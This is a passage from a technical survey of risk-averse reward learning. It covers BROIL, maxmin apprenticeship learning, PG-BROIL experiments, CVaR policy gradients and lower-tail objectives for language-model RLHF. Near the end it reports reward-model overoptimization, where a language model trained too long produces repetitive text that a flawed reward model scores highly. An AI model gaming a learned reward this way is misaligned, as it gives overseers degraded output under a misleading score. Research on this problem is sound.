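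The discrepancy arises because BROIL averages over the robot's random choices before computing the tail. That makes sense for a robot that will handle hundreds of such jars, since its average return will be close to 4.5 under either hypothesis. For a single irreversible decision, an engineer may prefer a deterministic policy. Requiring one adds yes-or-no variables, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

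Planning with a single known reward never requires such a mixture. As *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the possible occupancies form a polytope whose corners are the occupancies of deterministic policies. Expected return is linear over this polytope, so at least one corner is always optimal. CVaR is concave, so its maximum can lie between corners.

The mixture in the jar example also changes abruptly with $\lambda$. It stays at 25% until $\lambda$ reaches 0.75, and above that the best policy always puts the jar away. A slight increase in $\lambda$ may therefore leave the policy unchanged or make it very different.

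### Why the policy needs no memory

BROIL searches only stationary policies, which ignore everything that happened before the current state. Allowing policies with memory would not improve its objective. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for any policy with memory in a discounted task, some stationary policy has the same occupancies. Both policies therefore have the same expected return under every reward hypothesis, and so the same mean and CVaR over the posterior. This argument assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. If a person could object halfway through, a policy that remembered the objection might do better.

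CVaR over chance in the environment is different because it depends on how returns vary between runs. In a task adapted from Laroche and colleagues, an agent can either work, which earns 1 point, or quit, which ends the task. One policy counts its steps and quits after working three times, so it always earns 3. A policy without memory can match its occupancies by working with probability 75% at every step. It also earns 3 on average, but in a quarter of runs it quits at once and earns nothing. At a 25% tail fraction, the CVaR over runs is 3 for the policy that counts and 0 for the other. BROIL gives both policies the same score if only the value of a point is uncertain.

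Researchers who optimize CVaR over randomness in the environment therefore have to search over policies that depend on history, which is much harder. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) added the current tail fraction to the state and updated it after every transition. It claimed that a fine enough grid of tail fractions would yield a policy arbitrarily close to the optimal one. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refuted this claim with a counterexample.

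They explain that in the dual form of CVaR, the agent must commit to a policy before the adversary shifts any probability within its limit, but Chow and colleagues' calculation in effect lets the agent choose its actions after seeing how the adversary has divided that limit among the next states. The calculation can therefore overstate what any real policy achieves. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, add that in some tasks no single policy of this kind is optimal for all initial tail fractions, whatever algorithm produces it. BROIL avoids the problem because it solves for all the states at once and never divides the tail among them.

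A BROIL policy is best only for the starting distribution $p_0$ used in the linear program, whereas with one known reward, some policy is best from every starting state. The difference arises because BROIL lets a good result from one starting state offset a poor result from another under the same reward hypothesis. A policy computed for robots that start evenly spread over a building may therefore be a bad choice for a robot that always starts in the same corner.

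### Machine replacement

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a standard maintenance problem that involves no demonstrations. A factory has many machines, each of which passes through four states as it ages. In each state the factory can replace the worn parts or do nothing. Both costs are uncertain. The replacement cost follows a normal distribution, while the cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low mean but a long tail of expensive breakdowns. This tail gets longer as the machine ages. The discount factor was 0.95, and a machine was equally likely to start in any state.

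They drew 2,000 reward functions from these distributions and maximized the soft-robust objective for absolute return at $\alpha = 0.99$. With $\lambda = 1$, only the mean counts, and the best policy never replaces anything. With $\lambda = 0$, the best policy always replaces parts in the oldest state and sometimes does so in the second and third. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ also led to randomized policies, which greatly improved CVaR for a small loss in mean return.

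A randomized policy is easy to justify in a factory with many machines, where a 30% chance of replacement means replacing parts in about 30% of them. This spreads the risk between two uncertain costs. However, a 1% tail of 2,000 samples contains only 20 reward functions, so a few extreme draws can strongly affect the policy. The reported CVaR is also likely to be somewhat optimistic if it is computed from the same samples used to choose the policy.

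### Maxmin apprenticeship learning

The occupancy constraints in BROIL come from an older family of methods, which includes the maxmin approach of Syed and colleagues. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of $k$ known basis rewards, with weights that are unknown but not negative. In their driving task, for example, the basis rewards are for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Their algorithm, linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), finds the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the demonstrator:

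$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_{i}\big[V^i(\pi) - V^i(\pi_E)\big],$$

where $V^i$ is the expected return under the $i$-th basis reward and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The worst case always puts all the weight on one basis reward, so the program needs only $k$ constraints to cover every possible weighting.

The value $v^*$ is never negative, because copying the demonstrator gives an improvement of zero. Apart from errors in estimating the demonstrator's returns, LPAL's policy is therefore at least as good as the demonstrator's under every admissible reward. This guarantee holds without a prior over the weights or an assumption that the demonstrator is competent. The policy can also be much better than the demonstrator's. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) showed this for MWAL, an earlier algorithm with the same objective.

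The driving experiments reveal a limitation. Syed and colleagues designed three demonstrators, each of which was the best possible on one basis reward and mediocre on the other two. They then averaged the return of each policy over 10,000 random weightings:

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's return | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast but hits cars and leaves the road | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
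| Avoids cars but is slow and leaves the road | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road but is slow and hits cars | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

No policy can be faster than the fast demonstrator, so $v^*$ is zero in that case. Every policy that matches the demonstrator's speed and is no worse on the other two rewards, including a copy of the demonstrator, then has the same maxmin score. Syed and colleagues attribute LPAL's lower returns to its poor choices among such tied policies. In BROIL, any positive $\lambda$ would break a tie in favour of the policy with the higher mean.

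### The ambiguous demonstration

Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with LPAL and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on their grid of red and white cells. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, matches the demonstrator's average feature counts and otherwise makes the behaviour as random as possible. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the tail contained 100 of the 2,000 posterior samples.

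With $\lambda = 0$, the absolute-return version of BROIL takes a shortcut through a red cell, while the baseline-regret version avoids red cells completely, for the reasons given in the section on measuring the tail. As $\lambda$ increases, the baseline-regret version takes more shortcuts. At $\lambda = 1$ the two versions are equivalent, because subtracting the demonstrator's mean return changes every policy's score by the same amount.

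The absolute-return policy's action also differs from the demonstrator's in one cell that the demonstrator visited. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper suspected that two actions were tied, but Brown and colleagues attribute the difference in the published version to the reliability parameter $\beta = 10$, which allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. With a much larger $\beta$, the policy matched every demonstrated action.

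LPAL and maximum entropy IRL both produced highly random policies. The LPAL policy avoided red but did not always reach the exit quickly, while the maximum entropy policy sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit. Both versions of BROIL had much better returns over the posterior.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems. Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the posterior rather than on a true reward chosen for the grid. BROIL maximizes exactly that score, so no other method could have beaten it on the samples it used. The maximum entropy policy was also at a disadvantage because it was random by design. Planning an optimal route for the reward that the maximum entropy method learned would probably have removed much of the wandering.

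LPAL was at a disadvantage because it had no information about which features were good or bad. Brown and colleagues allowed weights of either sign, which is equivalent to Syed and colleagues' own suggestion for this situation: adding the negative of every basis reward. The worst case then becomes

$$-\max_j \big|\mu_j(\pi) - \mu_j(\pi_E)\big|,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the count of feature $j$. The highest possible value is zero, and a policy reaches it only by matching all the demonstrator's feature counts. If the demonstrator crossed six white cells and the robot starts two cells from the exit, leaving promptly counts against the robot. With signed features, LPAL would at least have known that crossing more cells was not a benefit.

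### Is maxmin too cautious?

Critics of maxmin usually object that it gives an absurd hypothesis as much influence as a plausible one. Brown and colleagues add that LPAL's worst-case reward may contradict the demonstrations. In the grid, for example, that reward can make white cells pleasant and leaving a loss, even though the demonstrator headed for the exit.

LPAL and the baseline-regret version of BROIL at $\lambda = 0$ both avoided red, so the experiment doesn't show that maxmin is too cautious about red. LPAL did worse because it imitated the demonstrator's feature counts too closely.

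A defender of maxmin can point out that optimizing CVaR also means planning against an adversary, as its dual form shows, and that the two methods differ only in how much the adversary may change the probabilities of the reward functions.

This matters when the posterior is wrong. If a harsh penalty for red should have a probability of 10% but a poorly chosen prior reduces it to 0.01%, CVaR at a 5% tail fraction raises its weight only to 0.2%. Maxmin protects fully against the harsh penalty, provided that the penalty remains among the admissible rewards. Two of the NeurIPS reviewers raised the problem of a misspecified prior, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

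Maxmin also need not lead to inaction. A car that never merges onto a highway does badly under any reward that values reaching its destination. If the demonstrator merged, maxmin relative to the demonstrator counts the failure to merge as a loss and gives no reason to prefer waiting. An engineer can also reduce overcaution by excluding rewards that the evidence clearly contradicts, as Lazzati and Metelli do when they work with the feasible set.

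These replies are persuasive when the features are complete, the demonstrator's feature counts are accurate and the agent faces the same task as the demonstrator. In the top right corner of the red-floor grid, the agent cannot copy the demonstrator, so the argument that $v^*$ is never negative does not apply. A maxmin policy may still be the best choice there for someone who distrusts every available prior. With a credible posterior, BROIL makes better use of the evidence because it can distinguish a likely danger from one that is barely possible.

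### Runtime and size

On a 60-by-60 grid with 3,600 states, the BROIL program took an average of 119 seconds to solve on a laptop. Brown and colleagues contrast this with the 2 hours that Chow and colleagues' method took on a grid of similar size. The two times are not directly comparable, because Chow and colleagues' method addresses the harder problem of randomness in the environment and aims to produce policies for all tail fractions and starting states in one run.

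LPAL is a closer comparison. Syed and colleagues report that it took 31 seconds on a grid with 4,096 states and 589 seconds on one with 65,536, using an ordinary desktop computer of the time. Their linear program had only 64 basis rewards, whereas BROIL needs a slack variable and a constraint for every sampled hypothesis. Brown and colleagues also tested BROIL with thousands of hypotheses, but on problems with only 100 states.

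The 119 seconds also exclude the time needed to obtain the posterior. For the small red-and-white grid, Brown and colleagues discarded the first 500 sampling steps and kept every fifth after that, so 2,000 samples required about 10,500 steps, each of which involved solving a planning problem. On a large grid, this sampling could easily take longer than solving the linear program. One NeurIPS reviewer suggested separating the two running times by testing BROIL on large planning problems with a hand-written distribution over rewards.

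The number of variables grows with the number of states. A grid of 3,600 cells with four moves each has 14,400 occupancies, which is manageable, but an Atari game has far too many screens to list. A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, so its states cannot be listed without approximation. The program also needs every transition probability in advance, and Javed and colleagues point out that these are unknown in many tasks of interest.

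## Optimizing the lower tail by policy gradient

The linear program requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Brown and colleagues suggested using policy gradient methods to handle continuous states and actions. Javed and colleagues developed that idea into an algorithm, PG-BROIL, which also works when the transition probabilities are unknown.

### How PG-BROIL works

A policy gradient method represents the policy as a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually a neural network. The network takes a state as input, such as a list of joint angles, and outputs action probabilities, so nobody has to list the states. The algorithm runs the policy and then makes the actions that worked out well more probable. Leaving discounting aside, the direction of the update for a single reward $r$ is

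$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho(\pi_\theta, r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A^{r}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The advantage $A^r(s,a)$ is how much more return action $a$ brings in state $s$ under reward $r$ than the policy's actions bring on average. The formula contains no transition probabilities because it uses recorded trajectories (rollouts) instead.

PG-BROIL extends this to many reward hypotheses by repeating six steps:

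1. Run the current policy and record the rollouts.
2. Add up the reward along these rollouts under every hypothesis $r_i$, and average the totals to estimate the policy's return $v_i$.
3. Try each $v_i$ as the threshold $\sigma$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, and keep the one with the highest value.
4. Give each hypothesis the weight $c_i = p_i\big(\lambda + \tfrac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\mathbf{1}[v_i \le \sigma]\big)$, where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the hypothesis is in the tail and 0 otherwise.
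5. For every recorded action, multiply its advantage under each hypothesis by $c_i$ and add up the results.
6. Use these sums as the advantages in a standard policy gradient algorithm, and update $\theta$.

In most of their experiments, Javed and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the last step. PPO limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update.

The extra hypotheses require more computation but no more rollouts, since the reward does not affect how the robot moves. Advantages are linear in the reward, so each update is the same as an ordinary update on one blended reward, $\sum_i c_i r_i$, whose weights change as hypotheses enter and leave the tail.

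To optimize baseline regret, the engineer subtracts the demonstrator's return from each $v_i$ before step 3. That return doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it affects the update only by changing which hypotheses are in the tail. If the policy and the demonstrator encounter a feature equally often, uncertainty about its weight has no effect on baseline regret.

### A worked update

Suppose three equally likely reward hypotheses give the current policy returns of 10, 4 and 1, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression equals 0 at $\sigma = 10$, 2 at $\sigma = 4$ and 1 at $\sigma = 1$. The algorithm therefore chooses $\sigma = 4$, and the CVaR is 2.

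The tail holds half the probability. It contains the whole of the low hypothesis, which has a probability of one third, and half of the middle one. The exact gradient of CVaR therefore puts a weight of 2/3 on the low hypothesis and 1/3 on the middle one. The formula that Javed and colleagues printed gives 2/3 to both:

| Hypothesis | Return | Exact CVaR weight | Printed CVaR weight | Exact weight at λ = 0.5 | Printed weight at λ = 0.5 |
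|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Middle | 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Low | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The printed derivation holds $\sigma$ fixed while the policy changes, but $\sigma$ here is the middle hypothesis's return, so it changes with the policy. This error can reverse the direction of an update. For example, if a small policy change raised the middle return by 0.1 and lowered the low return by 0.08, the CVaR would fall by 0.02, but the printed weights give a rise of about 0.013.

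Only the hypothesis at the edge of the tail gets the wrong weight, and reducing that weight until the CVaR weights add up to 1 corrects it. With $N$ equally likely hypotheses, the excess is at most $1/((1-\alpha)N)$. For a 5% tail, it is at most 0.01 with 2,000 hypotheses but can reach 1 with 20.

### Experiments with known priors

Javed and colleagues ran six experiments, all with few hypotheses:

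| Task | Source of the hypotheses | Number | Tail fraction | Number in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Given prior | 7 | 5% | 1 |
| Pointmass navigation | Given prior | 5 | 4% | 1 |
| Reacher | Given prior | 3 | 10% | 1 |
| TrashBot | Preferences | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Reacher with a changed layout | Preferences | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Atari Boxing | Preferences | 20 | 10% | 2 |

When the worst hypothesis alone makes up the tail, CVaR equals the return under that hypothesis. At $\lambda = 0$, four of these six experiments are therefore maxmin problems over the listed hypotheses.

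In CartPole, a cart balances a pole while moving along a track. The reward at each step is the cart's position times an unknown number $b$, with seven equally likely values from −1 to 0.2. One unit to the left of centre, the reward averages 0.4 per step across these values, but the worst case is −0.2. At the centre, the reward is 0 for every value of $b$. As $\lambda$ fell, the trained policies had a higher CVaR and a lower mean return.

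The boundary error matters here because each hypothesis has a probability of 14%, well above the 5% tail. The printed formula gives the worst hypothesis a CVaR weight of 2.86 instead of 1. An update at $\lambda = 0.5$ therefore points in the direction that exact weights would give at about $\lambda = 0.26$. The experiment still shows a trade-off between the mean and the tail, but the values of $\lambda$ may overstate the weight on the mean.

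In pointmass navigation, a robot moves towards a goal and can cut through a gray region. The region's effect on the reward is +50 with 40% probability, +40 with 30%, 0 with 20%, −40 with 5% and −500 with 5%, which averages +5. (The printed reward formula reverses these signs, but the discussion uses the signs given here.) With a high $\lambda$, the robot went straight through the region. At $\lambda = 0.45$ it partly avoided the region, and at low values it took a longer path almost entirely around it.

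The Reacher task uses a simulated arm with two joints. A red region near the arm adds 2 to the reward with 80% probability, subtracts 2 with 10% probability, and leaves it unchanged with 10% probability. The arm entered the region in fewer episodes as $\lambda$ decreased.

### Experiments with learned posteriors

For the other three tasks, Javed and colleagues used Bayesian REX to infer rewards from preferences. They ran 20,000 sampling steps but kept only 20 samples. They compared PG-BROIL with five other methods:

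- Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy the demonstrator's actions.
- GAIL trains the agent to match the demonstrator's states and actions.
- Risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL) adds CVaR over trajectories to GAIL.
- Preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) optimizes the single reward that best fits the preferences.
- Bayesian REX optimizes the mean reward, which is PG-BROIL's objective at $\lambda = 1$.

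The first three methods received only the better trajectory from each pair.

In TrashBot, a robot should collect pieces of trash in a white area without entering the gray border. The reward has three features: being in the white area, being in the gray area, and picking up trash. One of the researchers steered the robot to produce three pairs of trajectories. The preferred trajectories spent more time in the white area, so the preferences didn't show whether the person valued being there or picking up trash. In the new Reacher task, the agent learned from five preferences over demonstrations that never entered the uncertain region. During training and testing, that region sometimes lay between the arm and the goal.

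| Method | TrashBot: trash collected | TrashBot: steps in gray | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| PBRL | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The TrashBot results are averages over 10 random seeds with 100 test episodes each, at $\lambda = 0.8$. The mean reward gave roughly equal weight to the white area and the trash, so the policy trained on it gained little by collecting trash. But many of the sampled rewards put a negative weight on the white area, and a robot that stays there does badly under those rewards. At this $\lambda$, the exact weights are 24% for the worst hypothesis and 4% for each of the other 19, which was apparently enough to make the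 robot collect trash.

A separate comparison in the appendix is less favourable to PG-BROIL, which collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps per episode in the gray area instead of 0.1. GAIL, trained for 16.4 million steps instead of 200,000, spent 0.35 steps in the gray area but still collected only 3.3 pieces.

The Reacher results come from three seeds at $\lambda = 0.15$. The posterior weight on the uncertain region ranged from −1 to +1 and was positive on average. PG-BROIL spent more steps at the target than Bayesian REX, but its lead is small compared with the variation between episodes, which has a standard deviation over 60 for both methods. The methods differ more clearly in steps in the uncertain region. Nothing in the demonstrations showed that region to be harmful, so this difference reflects caution, and whether the caution was worthwhile depends on the true reward.

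In Atari Boxing, the agent learned from three preferences over four weak demonstrations. The features were hitting the opponent, getting hit, and staying away. The mean and best-fitting rewards both emphasized landing hits, which kept the agent within the opponent's reach. PG-BROIL landed an average of 23.9 more hits than it received over three seeds at $\lambda = 0.3$, while the other five methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7.

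For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report results for the best $\lambda$ they tried. An engineer who doesn't know the true reward can't check which $\lambda$ scores highest, so these results probably overstate what the method would achieve in practice.

### Why the updates are unstable

In pointmass navigation, the policy trained at $\lambda = 0$ had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained at $\lambda = 0.2$. Since $\lambda = 0$ optimizes only CVaR, the algorithm had failed to find the best policy for its objective. Javed and colleagues suspect the cause is the indicator function, which switches hypotheses in and out of the tail abruptly.

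The jar example from the previous section shows how this can happen. If the robot puts the jar away with probability $p$, its return is $2 + 10p$ if the person wants a tidy bench and $6 - 6p$ if the person needs the jar. The best CVaR is 4.5, at $p = 0.25$. The exact gradient is +10 below that point and −6 above it. With a step size of 0.02, an algorithm that starts at $p = 0.24$ jumps to 0.44, then goes to 0.32, 0.20, 0.40, 0.28, 0.16, 0.36 and back to 0.24. The policy's CVaR varies between about 3.4 and 4.4 and never settles. Smaller steps would reduce the swings but slow learning.

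Javed and colleagues also tried the entropic risk measure, which has no abrupt switch. It weights every hypothesis in proportion to $p_i e^{-k v_i}$, where $k$ sets the degree of caution. For returns of 10, 4 and 1 and $k = 0.1$, the weights are 19%, 34% and 47%. Despite this smooth weighting, its stability in CartPole was similar to that of CVaR. In pointmass navigation at low $\lambda$, the robot crossed the edge of the gray region, which the CVaR version had avoided.

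Another cause may be the small number of hypotheses in the tail. With 20 independent samples, a hypothesis with 5% posterior probability is missing from the set 36% of the time, and then the algorithm has no protection against it. Because of such gaps, the CVaR of a sampled set is on average higher than that of the full posterior.

Noise in the estimated returns has the opposite effect. Suppose two hypotheses both have a true return of 5, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate averages 4.5, so the tail looks worse than it is, and the algorithm may base its update on the wrong hypothesis. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes more generally that the sampled CVaR estimator is biased, although the bias disappears as the sample grows.

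### Methods for randomness in the environment

Most research on CVaR policy gradients concerns randomness in the environment. The tail then consists of the worst rollouts instead of the worst reward hypotheses, and the algorithm learns only from those rollouts. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that the effective sample size is the tail fraction times the number of rollouts, so with 20 rollouts and a 10% tail, the algorithm learns from two rollouts on average. If the worst rollouts all have the same return, the gradient can vanish.

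PG-BROIL scores every rollout under every hypothesis in the tail, so it discards none. It therefore doesn't need methods for recovering discarded rollouts, but some of the other changes those methods make may be useful.

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every rollout but cap its return at $C$. They prove that maximizing the average capped return also maximizes CVaR if $C$ equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy. Since that value is unknown beforehand, their algorithm moves $C$ part of the way towards the current policy's VaR after each update. It also sets a minimum for $C$, for example slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

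All six runs with return capping learned to take the safe route in a maze where the short route passes a guard who sometimes imposes a large random penalty. With standard CVaR policy gradient, none of the six runs reached the goal. A PPO version learned the safe route in two runs and the risky route in one, and failed to reach the goal in three. But return capping was highly sensitive to the minimum cap in this maze, and the theoretically correct value worked worst because it led the agent to settle on the short route.

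Mead and colleagues tested only randomness in the environment. If each hypothesis's return were capped in PG-BROIL, hypotheses with returns above the cap would still contribute no gradient. But adjusting the threshold gradually might reduce the jumps in $\sigma$.

Luo and Delage add a second estimate of the same objective. CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, and an agent can learn quantiles step by step from every transition, including those in successful rollouts. Their algorithm trains a network to predict the quantiles of future return and combines the resulting gradient with the usual CVaR gradient. They tested it over 10 seeds in a maze, a lunar landing task and a pendulum task, each with noise added to the reward in some places. In the maze, standard CVaR policy gradient failed and return capping found the safe route with only some seeds, while the new method learned it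 quickly. In lunar landing, only the new method almost always landed on the side without noise. They have not proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

These tests also cover only randomness in the environment, even though the noise is in the reward. The agent observes each noisy reward and can then update its target quantile. With a reward posterior, the agent never observes which hypothesis is true, so the step-by-step quantile calculation does not apply directly.

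*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows why protecting against chance may not be enough. Agents chose between a short route through a hazard and a safer route, with few observations of how often the hazard caused a crash. The uncertainty was again about the environment rather than the reward. An agent that optimized CVaR using its best estimate of the crash probability drove into the hazard while observations were scarce, whereas an agent that considered a set of plausible probabilities stayed safe throughout.

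### Methods for epistemic uncertainty

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method on a distribution over rewards, but aims for diverse behaviour rather than a better lower tail. In a small example, the policy spreads its actions over the best choices for each reward function, in proportion to that function's probability. A robot with this policy would still act on the most probable reward most of the time, no matter how bad the result might be under another.

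The method closest to PG-BROIL here is in Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*. They optimize CVaR and other coherent risk measures over a posterior, but their posterior is over transition probabilities. They derive the gradient from the dual form, in which an adversary reweights the hypotheses. They tested the method on Frozen Lake, a small grid task, with 50 independent data sets. When each data set had only five points, the average cost was 37.06 for a policy based on the single best-fitting model, 33.89 for the posterior mean, and 32.85 for CVaR at a 10% tail fraction. The best possible cost was 32.50. Most of the improvement came from averaging over the posterior.

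Wang and colleagues also prove that the mean squared error of their gradient is at most a constant divided by the number of posterior samples. For a fixed posterior, they guarantee convergence only to a point where small changes no longer help, because the objective is not convex in the policy's parameters. Under further assumptions, they prove that the policy's performance approaches the best possible as new data narrow the posterior to the true model. PG-BROIL uses a fixed posterior, and its objective is also not convex in a neural network's parameters, so it lacks the linear program's guarantee of finding the best policy.

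More samples should take little extra computation in PG-BROIL because it can reuse its rollouts, whereas each new transition model in Wang and colleagues' setting requires evaluating the policy again. When rewards are linear in known features, an engineer can estimate each action's advantage for each feature once, then compute its advantage under any hypothesis with a dot product. Using 2,000 samples instead of 20 would put 100 hypotheses in a 5% tail and nearly eliminate the boundary error.

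## Lower-tail objectives for language models

Most people meet preference-trained policies in the form of large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers usually train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any response. It uses the same Bradley–Terry likelihood as Bayesian REX. Finally, a policy gradient algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to write high-scoring responses. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a learned reward $r$, it maximizes

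$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this last training stage. In this section, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, not the reliability of a person. Each response gets one score, so its return equals its reward.

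Researchers use "risk-averse" for two different changes to this objective. The first aims to improve the responses that a single, trusted reward model scores lowest. The second, used in BROIL, aims to improve the policy's performance under the worst of several reward hypotheses.

### The worst responses under one reward model

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm meant to reduce toxic replies to hostile prompts. The algorithm generates a batch of responses to different prompts and at first updates the model on all of them, so that the model also learns from successes. It then gradually drops the responses with the highest returns until only the chosen fraction with the lowest returns remains.

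They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online texts in a non-toxic one. Automatic classifiers scored the results. These are the average scores on the hardest prompts over three training runs, where higher is better:

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
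| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The improvement on film reviews is the largest but least certain, because the standard deviation between runs was 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. The risk-averse model became slightly worse at predicting real positive reviews.

The table shows averages over hard prompts, which can hide an occasional terrible answer to an easy one. The algorithm has a similar bias because it ranks the whole batch together, so replies to hostile prompts tend to fill the tail. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tail separately for each prompt, so the worst 10% of answers to a harmless prompt matter as much as the worst 10% of answers to a hostile one.

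Their model also takes the tail fraction as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. During training, one small network predicts the threshold $\sigma$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for each prompt and tail fraction. Another uses the tail fraction to set how several sets of model weights are mixed. In tests with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues report that a single model performed about as well as separate models trained for each tail fraction. Setting the tail fraction through the weights controlled the model more reliably than writing it into the prompt.

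*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the lower tail to improve reasoning rather than safety. The reward is 1 if a program confirms that an answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't have to be learned. The standard algorithm compares each answer's score with the average for the same question, so it learns nothing from a question that the model always gets wrong. *RiskPO* adds up scores over bundles of questions, gives extra weight to the worst bundles and ignores the best. Ren and colleagues report better results than the standard algorithm in mathematics and coding.

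Successful training makes bad responses rare, so methods that learn from them have few to learn from. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that even a one-in-a-million failure matters when a model answers billions of queries. They train a second language model to produce low-scoring responses that the original model might plausibly give, and then lower the probability of those responses in the original model.

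In a toy test, the model completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, few enough to calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then levelled off. The paper's method kept reducing it, with almost the same average reward. Each of the method's updates takes about twice as much computation, so it ran for half as many updates.

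None of these methods protects against a mistake in the reward model. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a language model trained too long on a learned reward. When asked to name a company that gives back to the community, the language model repeated phrases like "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored this response 7.1, while a larger and more reliable reward model scored it −0.9. An algorithm that selects the worst responses under the first reward model would have counted this one among the best.

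### Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

Researchers call it overoptimization when the learned reward keeps rising but the true quality of the responses falls. To prevent it, they need to know where the reward model is likely to be wrong.

A simple way to estimate uncertainty in a learned reward is to train an ensemble of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data. The models differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

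Because five large networks take a lot of memory, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) proposes ensembles whose members differ only in a linear layer or in LoRA weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original network fixed and trains a small correction to its weight matrices. In a review of such work, Yang and colleagues report that LoRA ensembles helped about as much as full ensembles in choosing among sampled responses, while last-layer ensembles helped only a little.

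Yang and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which needs only one trained network. They train the LoRA weights and then measure how sharply the posterior probability falls as the weights move away from their trained values in each direction. A sharp fall means the data determine the weights well in that direction. This curvature defines a Gaussian distribution over the weights with covariance $\Sigma$. If $g$ is the gradient of a response's score with respect to the weights, the variance of the score is about $g^\top \Sigma\, g$. The variance is high if the score depends on weights that the comparisons left uncertain.

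Bayesian last-layer methods treat everything except the final layer as known, as Bayesian REX does for Atari. The posterior is then small enough to handle without sampling. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026), these methods provide a Gaussian for each response's score using one forward pass and one matrix multiplication. The Gaussian is approximate because the Bradley–Terry likelihood does not produce an exactly Gaussian posterior.

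### Turning the uncertainty into a penalty

PPO needs one score per response, so the scores from several reward models have to be combined. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine scores from five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If the five models are equally likely, the minimum is the CVaR at a 20% tail fraction. It is also the CVaR at every smaller fraction, so choosing a 5% tail instead would not change the objective.

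Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one calculation. They imagine an adversary who replaces the distribution $p$ over a response's reward with another distribution $Q$. Changing it costs the adversary $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

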